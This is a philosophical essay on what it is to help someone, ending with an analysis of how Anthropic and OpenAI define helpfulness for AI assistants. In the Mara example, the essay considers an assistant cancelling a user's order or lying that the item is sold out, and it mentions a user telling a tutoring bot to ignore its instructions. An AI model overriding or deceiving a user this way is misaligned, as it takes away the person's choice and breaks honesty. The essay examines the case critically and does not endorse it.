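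*Thinking About Imperfect Duties* (Herman, 2014) comes closer to an account of helping itself, through a puzzle about gratitude. A favour can leave the recipient with a debt even when nobody expected a return, and the debt seems deeper the more freely the helper gave. This would be odd if gratitude were compensation for what the helper gave up, since we would then expect a willing helper to be owed less. Herman suggests that when people can't act for themselves, a helper stands in for their agency, which leaves them awkwardly dependent. By taking on a debt of gratitude, they commit themselves to helping in turn when the occasion arises, and so assert that they are the helper's equal. That would explain why nobody else can settle the debt for them and why the helper can't cancel it.

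Standing in for someone's agency seems to mean doing what they would have done if they could. This fits the end-based view, and it covers the man whose heart has stopped better than a definition that requires him to be trying. But it doesn't describe all help. A neighbour who takes one end of a piano adds to the owner's efforts without replacing them, and a nurse who puts a jaundiced baby under a lamp is doing something the baby could not have decided to do.

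Some of Herman's examples also show that gratitude can have a different object from help. Seven people swim out to a man floundering in the water, and one of them reaches him first. Herman thinks the man owes gratitude to the whole group and no special debt to the one whose hand he grabbed. This may well be right, yet if he were asked who helped him ashore, it would be strange to name the six who never reached him. In another example, a child trips and a stranger dashes in a few seconds before the parent. Herman says such help can be intrusive if there was no danger, because the parent might have been about to comfort the child or let the child learn to get up alone. Even if the stranger intruded, though, the stranger still helped the child.

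More recently, Herman proposed in *Challenges of Beneficence* that beneficence engages with people's ends instead of meeting their needs, and that there are three duties to provide assistance, not one. This brings the theory closer to Kant's talk of making other people's ends one's own.

### Sharing ends and giving offence

Kyla Ebels-Duggan goes further in *Against Beneficence* (2008), which is about love. Many philosophers think that loving someone means wanting to promote their welfare. Ebels-Duggan objects that this casts the lover as a benefactor, a role better suited to a parent with a small child than to two adults. She argues that adults who love each other should share ends. If one of them chooses to do something, the other has a reason to take it up as well, without first having to work out whether it will be good for the one who chose it. In *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, Stern and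 Watts list this among the theories that separate love from care, understood as seeking another person's good.

Suppose a woman decides to give a kidney to a stranger. The operation will do her body no good, and she isn't doing it for her own sake. If her husband's aim is to benefit her, he would have to try to talk her out of it or persuade himself that generosity will make her happier. If he shares her end, he drives her to the hospital and looks after the children for a fortnight. He has then plainly helped her, whether or not she is better off for it.

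That is further evidence that helping someone can consist in furthering their ends. It doesn't show that promoting a person's welfare isn't help, and Ebels-Duggan's argument doesn't depend on that claim. A husband who spends their whole marriage steering his wife towards what is good for her may not love her well, but he could be right that he was only trying to help, and he may sometimes have succeeded.

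In *Offensive Beneficence* (2016), Adam Cureton examines how an act can insult the person it benefits even when the helper is sincere, means no humiliation and really does some good. He pays particular attention to disabled people. The insult lies in what the act expresses about the recipient. For example, a blind customer asks a shop assistant where the milk is. The assistant fetches it, pays for it and speaks to her as if she were a young child. She has the milk and has saved some money, but she has good reason to be offended.

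Her annoyance would not be paradoxical if an insult cancelled the benefit. Kant seems to think it does when the benefactor is rich. He writes that rich benefactors have not rendered "a true benefit" if they show that they want to put the recipient under an obligation. He even doubts whether a rich man's aid to the poor counts as beneficence when injustice made him rich and them poor. But if a pompous landowner pays a family's rent, the family can still stay in its house. Kant's complaint makes better sense as a judgement about how much credit the landowner deserves, or about the harm that humiliation does alongside the help.

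### Helping people in need

A third possibility is that helping someone means meeting their needs. These can differ from both the recipient's idea of the good and the helper's, since either person can be wrong about what the recipient needs.

In the *Rhetoric* (book II, chapter 7), while advising public speakers on how to arouse or dispel gratitude, Aristotle defines kindness as "helpfulness towards some one in need", given for the recipient's advantage and not in return for anything or for the helper's own gain. The kindness is greater if the need is great, the moment is difficult, or the helper was the only one or the first to come forward. Even a small service to someone in poverty or exile can therefore be a great kindness, and Aristotle mentions a man who gave somebody a mat in the Lyceum.

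This definition of kindness takes helpfulness for granted. Aristotle tells speakers that they can deny a supposed kindness by showing that the helper acted from self-interest, by accident, or only to repay a favour. Showing this does not prove that no help was given. A plumber who mends a burst pipe for the usual fee helps the householder without doing her a kindness. The needs Aristotle has in mind are cravings, especially those that hurt when unsatisfied, so he does not set needs against wants. His kind man gives people something they badly want.

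David Wiggins draws a sharper, modern contrast between instrumental and absolute need in *Claims of Need* (1985). The adult who needed the long stick to get her marble had an instrumental need, as does someone who needs £200 to buy a suit at that price. People need something absolutely if, things being as they are, they will be harmed unless they have it. This doesn't depend on what they believe or want, so a woman with undiagnosed diabetes needs insulin even if she has never thought of asking for it.

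The view that helping means meeting needs appeals to people who want to do good without imposing their own tastes. A nurse who treats a newborn's jaundice meets a need without relying on the baby's idea of happiness or her own. But the view excludes too many kinds of help. Lending a friend £200 for a suit he doesn't need still helps him buy it, and most small favours between neighbours also help without meeting a need. The view also requires a theory of harm, because what a person needs depends on what would harm them to go without. If having to give up a life's work harms a sculptor, for example, then the sculptor may absolutely need marble.

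### A monument instead of a meal

Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, asks how we should compare what is at stake for different people when they have competing claims. A standard is subjective if it relies only on the preferences of the people affected, and otherwise objective. Scanlon's best-known example is a man who would go without a decent diet in order to build a monument to his god. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

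1. The man would rather have his monument than a decent diet.
2. If the strength of a claim to aid depended only on how strongly people prefer things, his claim to help with the monument would be at least as strong as a claim to help with getting enough to eat, assuming that both cost other people the same.
3. His claim to help with the monument is weaker than that.
4. So the strength of a claim does not depend only on preferences.

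The builder will reject the third step. He can say that he is the better judge of what matters to him. He knows what it is like to be hungry, he has thought about it, and he has put the monument first. People who will give him food but not stone for the monument are acting on their priorities instead of his.

Scanlon's side can concede that the monument matters more to the builder than bread does, because the claim is about what he can ask of other people, who must also consider many other requests. If strength of preference settled the order, fanatics would always come first. Kant's asymmetry also helps here, because people who decline to carry stone aren't making the builder eat. His objection is much stronger against someone who says that bread would be better *for him*. That person needs a theory of welfare on which the builder can be mistaken about his own good, and the ranking of claims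 doesn't supply one.

We do seem to use the objective standard, but Scanlon says the reasons why we should are inconclusive and possibly circular. A circle could arise if we say that hunger gives someone a stronger claim because food is more important than monuments, and then say that food is more important because it is the sort of thing people can reasonably ask others to provide.

The four steps concern the strength of claims, so they can't rule out that helping with the monument is help. A volunteer who spends the summer hauling stone has helped the man, even if she ought to have spent it in a soup kitchen. If he asks her for stone and she brings bread, he may eat it, feel better, and still tell her that it is no help. Both reactions make sense, because the bread eases his hunger but doesn't advance the monument, which is what he was talking about.

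### Care for someone's growth

Writers on care usually begin with the relationship between two people rather than with competing claims. Nel Noddings, whose *Caring* (1984) did much to establish care ethics, describes caring as close attention to another person together with a shift in one's own motives. The carer's energy flows towards the other person and may, but need not, flow towards that person's ends. Noddings gives the example of a teacher whose student hates mathematics. The teacher starts by trying to see the subject as the student does, as bleak, scary and boring, rather than by trying to win him over with dazzling demonstrations. At that point the student may have no mathematical ends for the teacher to serve.

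Noddings also holds that caring is complete only when the other person receives it as care. This resembles the acceptance condition in Tuomela's definition of helping, and it is more plausible for caring than for helping. People can receive help without knowing it, but they can hardly have a caring relationship with a secret benefactor.

Milton Mayeroff's *On Caring* (1971) defines caring for another person, in the fullest sense, as helping them grow. Mayeroff wants carers to follow the direction of the other person's growth rather than impose one. He also thinks that growing involves coming to care about something or someone beyond oneself. On this view, much of a person's growth consists in pursuing their own projects, so a father who listens to his daughter practise the violin she loves serves both her end and her development.

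Serving someone's ends doesn't always help them grow. A student who wants a good mark but doesn't want to learn anything may ask a friend to write his essay. If she agrees, she furthers his end but does nothing for his growth. Mayeroff would presumably say that she hasn't cared for him, though we would still say that she helped him get the mark.

*The Duty to Care* combines care ethics with Kant's duty of beneficence. It argues that people have fundamental needs that others must meet to cultivate, sustain or restore their agency, and it counts emotional and relational abilities, as well as reason, as part of agency. This covers some of the people who were difficult cases for the end-based view, since others can cultivate a baby's agency and restore a severely depressed man's. Baron and Fahmy similarly suggest that, on Kant's account, we promote children's happiness partly by helping them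 become adults who can set ends for themselves.

This explains why someone who values other people's ends should also look after people who currently have none, but it doesn't make such care a way of furthering an end. Enabling a child to have purposes later benefits the child now, and would do so even if nobody could guess what those purposes will be.

### Help that weakens self-help

Help meant to make people capable of acting for themselves can defeat its own purpose. Ellerman (2025), in *External Assistance to Autonomy*, calls this the helping-self-help conundrum: the more directly effective outside help is, the more it overrides or undercuts what people would do for themselves. The philosopher Leonard Nelson raised the same problem about teaching, asking how outside influences could affect a person so that he no longer lets outside influences affect him.

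Ellerman describes two forms of "unhelpful help". In the overriding form, helpers act as if they were in a helicopter above a maze, able to see the way out, and they use directions, rewards and penalties to push people along it. Ellerman finds this attitude in development agencies that attach detailed conditions to aid. In the undercutting form, helpers are merely generous. Emergency relief is often necessary, but aid that continues for as long as people need it can reward them for staying in need. Ellerman's remedy is to help indirectly, by changing people's circumstances so that they can do more for themselves. John Stuart Mill's similar test for philanthropy was whether assistance improved people's chances of succeeding by their own labour, skill and prudence without replacing these.

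Ellerman uses "unhelpful help" to mean help that fails to enhance autonomy. The phrase is not a contradiction, because the same act can help someone do one thing without helping them do another. A food parcel that arrives every week for ten years may help a family eat and make it harder for them to earn a living. Similarly, a tutor who rewrites a pupil's essay helps her hand it in on time but doesn't help her learn to write.

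When the recipients want to manage alone, as the pupil may and as many poor communities do, help that makes them dependent frustrates one of their own ends. Ellerman's criticism then fits the end-based view. But not everyone wants to be self-sufficient in everything. Ellerman cites the proverb about teaching people to fish instead of giving them fish. Suppose a woman expecting dinner guests that evening asks her neighbour for some of the many trout in his freezer, and he offers to teach her to fish instead. The lesson might be good for her, and he may sincerely believe in her independence, but she wanted fish for that evening's meal. He was free to keep his trout, but by offering the lesson as help, he has put his own end in place of hers, much as the aunt did with the piano.

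## Whether AI companies' definitions of helpfulness depart from everyday help

Like the woman who wanted trout for dinner, people who ask an AI assistant for something often want the thing itself and may not welcome a lesson instead. The companies that build these assistants have had to decide in advance what a helpful one should do, and Anthropic's definition includes the user's welfare. If everyday help means only serving people's ends, Anthropic may have changed what "helpful" means.

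### Anthropic's five considerations

In 2021, researchers at Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. By "helpful" they mainly meant that it should make a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, as long as this wasn't harmful.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, define helpfulness much more broadly. Anthropic uses this document, published in January 2026, to train its Claude models. Askell and colleagues write that by "helpfulness" they don't mean naive instruction-following or pleasing the user. They mean "a rich and structured notion" that reflects care for people's "deep interests and intentions". To be helpful, Claude should pay attention to five things:

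| Consideration | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate desires | What the person is asking for, read neither too literally nor too liberally | Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from |
| Final goals | The objectives behind the request | While fixing one bug, Claude should point out others, since the person probably wants the whole program to work |
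| Background desiderata | Standards the person expects but might not think to mention | Claude should keep to the programming language the person is using |
| Autonomy | The person's right to decide matters within their own life and purview | Claude can object to the way someone wants a bug fixed, but should then try to fix it that way |
| Wellbeing | The user's long-term flourishing | If a user says their boss will fire them unless they fix the code, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it |

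Immediate desires, final goals and background desiderata all concern what the person wants. Autonomy limits how far Claude may pursue anything else. Only wellbeing requires Claude to weigh the person's welfare in its own right.

When Anthropic announced the constitution, it explained "genuinely helpful" more briefly, as "benefiting the operators and users they interact with". Operators are the businesses and individuals who build products on Claude. Read literally, this is the welfare-based view. But many operators are companies, which have no life to go well or badly, so benefiting them presumably means serving their purposes. The longer account also says that Claude should treat people as adults who can determine what is good for them, so it is a better guide to what Anthropic means.

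Askell and colleagues add that Claude's helpfulness should come from care for users' flourishing. A caring motive alone doesn't decide whether an act is help, since Betty Benevolence cared about the burning man too. But wellbeing is also on the list of things Claude must attend to in order to be helpful, so it is more than a motive here.

### OpenAI's separate values

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision on 29 October 2026 that reorganises the guidance around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI calls this value the foundation of its approach and explains it as "understanding and helping people pursue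 what matters to them". That explanation is close to the end-based view of help.

The other values are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means leaving people better able to understand things, make their own choices and act on them. OpenAI's "care" includes both concern for people and careful work. It covers paying attention to the situation of anyone the model's work affects, respecting social and professional norms, and producing reliable work.

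Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI rejects both following instructions only literally and privately deciding what users "really" want. The first fails users in cases they didn't anticipate, and the second replaces their judgement with the assistant's. OpenAI's example is a user who is about to send an angry email and might regret it on reflection. The assistant can raise this, but it must not act as if the user had already made the decision it predicts. Those who hold that helping someone means serving their own ends have to observe the same restriction.

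OpenAI has other rules that protect users' welfare. In October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added a section to the Spec that discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The section has the highest level of authority, so users can't switch it off, even if they want an all-absorbing companion. But OpenAI presented this as guidance on wellbeing, not as a definition of helpfulness. Similarly, OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* lists empowering users and preventing serious harm as separate goals.

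### The argument that the meaning has changed

Someone who thinks that wellbeing-sensitive helpfulness departs from the everyday concept could argue as follows:

1. In everyday use, to help someone is always to further some end they have.
2. Wellbeing-sensitive helpfulness gives weight to the user's welfare, which may not be among the user's ends.
3. A definition of helpfulness that gives weight to something other than the recipient's ends changes the concept of help.
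4. So wellbeing-sensitive helpfulness changes the concept of help.

The claim about everyday use is the end-based view itself, and the cases of the jaundiced newborn and the severely depressed man count against it. But the argument doesn't need to cover babies, because users of an assistant can nearly always state what they want. A request like "help me with my essay" names the task. The argument could therefore claim only that when a capable adult asks for help with something, helping them means furthering that task or the goal behind it.

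Someone who asks for help with an essay and gets only advice about sleep has had no help with the essay, though the advice may still have helped them. If a man asks his neighbour to help him move a sofa, and she notices that one side of his face is drooping and calls an ambulance, she has helped him a great deal without helping with the sofa. Someone who thinks helping a person means serving their own ends can agree, since the man presumably wants to live. So even on that view, his request determines what counts as help with the sofa, but not everything that counts as helping him.

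A user's welfare is not always among the user's ends, although the overlap reply shows that it often is. The constitution's remarks on reliance include cases of both kinds. Askell and colleagues point out that someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case Claude can just supply it. If the user has said that they want to improve, teaching them serves one of their ends. Askell and colleagues also suggest that when a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. This person may want only the conversation.

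Under Askell and colleagues' general test, acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". What someone would want on reflection differs both from the ends they already have and from what is good for them, since a recluse might reflect for years and still endorse depending on nobody but Claude. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life, which they take to mean that flattery and fostering isolation are corrosive, and that paternalism and moralising are disrespectful. A user may disagree with any of this, so Anthropic gives weight to something that may lie outside the user's ends.

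The argument is weakest where it moves from the definition of helpfulness to the concept of help. Helpfulness is a quality of a person or a response, whereas help is something people do, and a standard for doing something well can include more than the activity itself. For example, a good driver is considerate to cyclists, but someone who frightens them is still driving. Similarly, an employer could reasonably expect a helpful librarian to notice that a reader looks ill, without believing that finding someone a book is help only if it does them good.

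Askell and colleagues' wording suggests that they use "help" in its everyday sense. They call helpfulness that creates serious risks undesirable, which would make little sense if nothing risky could be helpful. They write that failing to be helpful usually has a downside, though it is sometimes worth it. They also want Claude to say openly that it isn't helping when it declines all or part of a task. This evidence is limited because many of the risks they discuss are to other people or to Anthropic. A company could use the word normally when a request endangers others but redefine it when the request endangers only the user.

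### Four ways to answer Mara

To see what these standards imply, suppose Mara asks an assistant on her phone to order a third energy drink from an all-night shop. As in the case where her friend pours the can away, she is far behind in studying for her exam and has a heart condition. She told the assistant about the condition last month. A third can would harm her more than passing the exam would benefit her.

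The assistant might read Mara's request in light of her goal. If she has asked for the caffeine-free version by mistake, it can point this out and order the ordinary one when she confirms. This is a corrected request, like bringing spoons when someone asks for forks to eat soup. In a version of the Spec that it has since replaced, OpenAI (2025) told its models to follow the spirit of instructions as well as the letter, and to check with users who may have made a mistake before doing anything costly. On the end-based view, the assistant has helped Mara, but on the welfare-based view it hasn't, because the caffeine leaves her worse off.

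It might instead remind her about her heart and place the order if she still wants the drink. Anthropic recommends this approach in its example of the disputed bug fix, as does OpenAI in its example of the angry email. If the reminder changes her mind and she stays well, it has helped her on the welfare-based view. If she drinks the can anyway, the reminder has left her no better off, and it would be ordinary to say "I warned her, but it didn't help." On the end-based view, the reminder can help even if she ignores it, as long as she wants to make the choice with the facts in mind. If she was already thinking about her heart, the reminder probably doesn't help her on either view.

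The assistant could also decline to order the drink and tell her so, which wouldn't help her stay awake. Whether it would help *her* depends on the comparison. She would be better off than if the assistant had ordered the can, but no better off than if she had no assistant, since she wouldn't have had a third can then either. If not supplying something harmful were enough to count as help, every shop that was closed that night would have helped her too. "I helped him by refusing" sounds right about the gambler because he was counting on the loan. It would sound right about Mara only if she was relying on the assistant and wouldn't order the drink herself. Like Kant's reluctant aunt, the assistant that declines leaves her free to get what she wants elsewhere. Askell and colleagues want Claude always to be willing to tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere.

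Finally, suppose she orders the can herself, and the assistant acts against her wish by cancelling the order or falsely telling her that the shop has sold out. This helps her on the welfare-based view, since it spares her the harm, but it hinders her on the end-based view, unless a defender appeals to her background wish to stay well.

The table sets that background wish aside, because it would let the end-based view count almost anything that protects her.

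| What the assistant does | End-based view | Welfare-based view | Two-sense view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the caffeinated drink she meant | Helps | Doesn't help | Helps her stay awake, but doesn't do her good |
| Reminds her about her heart, then leaves the choice to her | Helps if she wants to decide with the facts in mind | Helps if she heeds it | Helps in either case |
| Declines and says so | Doesn't help | Helps if she was relying on it and goes without | Doesn't help her stay awake, but may do her good |
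| Cancels her own order | Hinders | Helps | Hinders her in staying awake, but does her good |

The three views disagree most sharply about cancelling the order, and the companies' guidance rules it out. OpenAI's 2025 Spec required models to keep to the tasks and limits agreed with the user, even when going beyond them seemed best for the user. For example, the assistant could suggest ways to deal with a difficult colleague but could never message the colleague on its own initiative. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to respect users' decisions about their own lives and basically never to lie to them.

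These documents call for refusal less often than the word "wellbeing" might suggest. The 2025 Spec told the assistant to refuse only when its chain of command, which sets whose instructions come first, required it. Askell and colleagues criticise refusals that cite possible but very unlikely harms, though the danger to Mara is not unlikely. They also object to doing a watered-down version of a task without saying so. For an adult like Mara, concern for wellbeing would mostly lead an assistant to mention the risk and let her decide. A defender of the end-based view can usually accept that as help.

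### Changing a word or choosing among its uses

A company might still want "helpful" to mean something new. Philosophers call the deliberate revision of a word's meaning conceptual engineering. In 1950 Rudolf Carnap described one form of it, explication, which replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that can serve similar purposes. Zoologists did this with "fish". The everyday word had covered whales and much else that lives in water, but zoologists could make many more generalisations with a narrower category that excluded whales.

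P. F. Strawson objected that revising a word's meaning in this way changes the subject. A physiology textbook, for example, won't help someone who wishes they understood the human heart. A revised meaning of "helpful" could cause the same problem. Suppose a father asks whether an assistant is helpful because he wants to know if it will explain what his daughter asks about. The company replies that it scores 95%, but the score measures the effect on users' long-term flourishing. The reply may be true and the score may be useful, but the reply doesn't answer his question.

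Defenders of conceptual engineering reply that redefining a word doesn't change the subject as long as the word still serves the same function. Zoologists who stopped counting whales as fish were still talking about fish. People use "helpful", roughly, to identify whom to turn to when they want something done or are in trouble. Most people would rather turn to someone who would mention Mara's heart, so a definition that leads an assistant to mention it could still serve that function, but not one that gave welfare so much weight that users rarely got what they asked for. Whether a revision changes the subject may therefore be a matter of degree.

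However, the companies may not have revised the word "help". To do so, they would have to use it in ways that ordinary speakers would reject, such as saying that ordering the can doesn't help Mara stay awake, or that keeping a user chatting against their interests and wishes helps them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to use the word like this.

A company can also choose one of the word's existing uses. A doctor who asks whether the tablets are helping is using the word in an ordinary way, to ask whether the patient is getting better. Anthropic's short gloss, which refers to benefiting people, looks like a choice of this kind. The five considerations don't, because most of them concern what the person wants.

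A company can also add a separate duty of care under the same name. A swimming teacher has to teach strokes and watch that nobody gets into difficulty. If the club's handbook calls both "good teaching", it stretches the label a little, but nobody will confuse rescuing a child with teaching one to swim. OpenAI avoids even this by giving the duties separate names. Mowshowitz thinks the 2026 revision lost something else when it removed sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI described much of what it cut as style guidance, and Mowshowitz replies that loving humanity isn't a style. That is a fair criticism of the character OpenAI is aiming for, but an assistant, like a plumber, can help someone without loving humanity.

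How to classify Anthropic's list depends on which account of "help" is right. On the two-sense view, Askell and colleagues have combined two existing uses and added a rule about respecting people's decisions. If "help" has one broad meaning, something like making things go better or more easily, they are advising on how to weigh the different ways of doing that. The list contains something foreign to help only on the end-based view. Defenders of that view can still treat concern for wellbeing as an additional duty without changing what they mean by "help".

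Another part of Anthropic's definition is further from everyday usage. Askell and colleagues write that helpfulness gives "appropriate trust and weight to different stakeholders in an interaction". In everyday speech, help always has a recipient, and what helps one person may be no use to another. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a developer has set up a maths tutor that may give hints but not solutions, and a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve an algebra problem. OpenAI wanted the assistant to keep giving hints. Doing so helps the developer run a tutoring service and may help the student learn algebra, but it doesn't help the student get out of doing the work. Calling the response "helpful" therefore leaves unclear whom it helps and with what.
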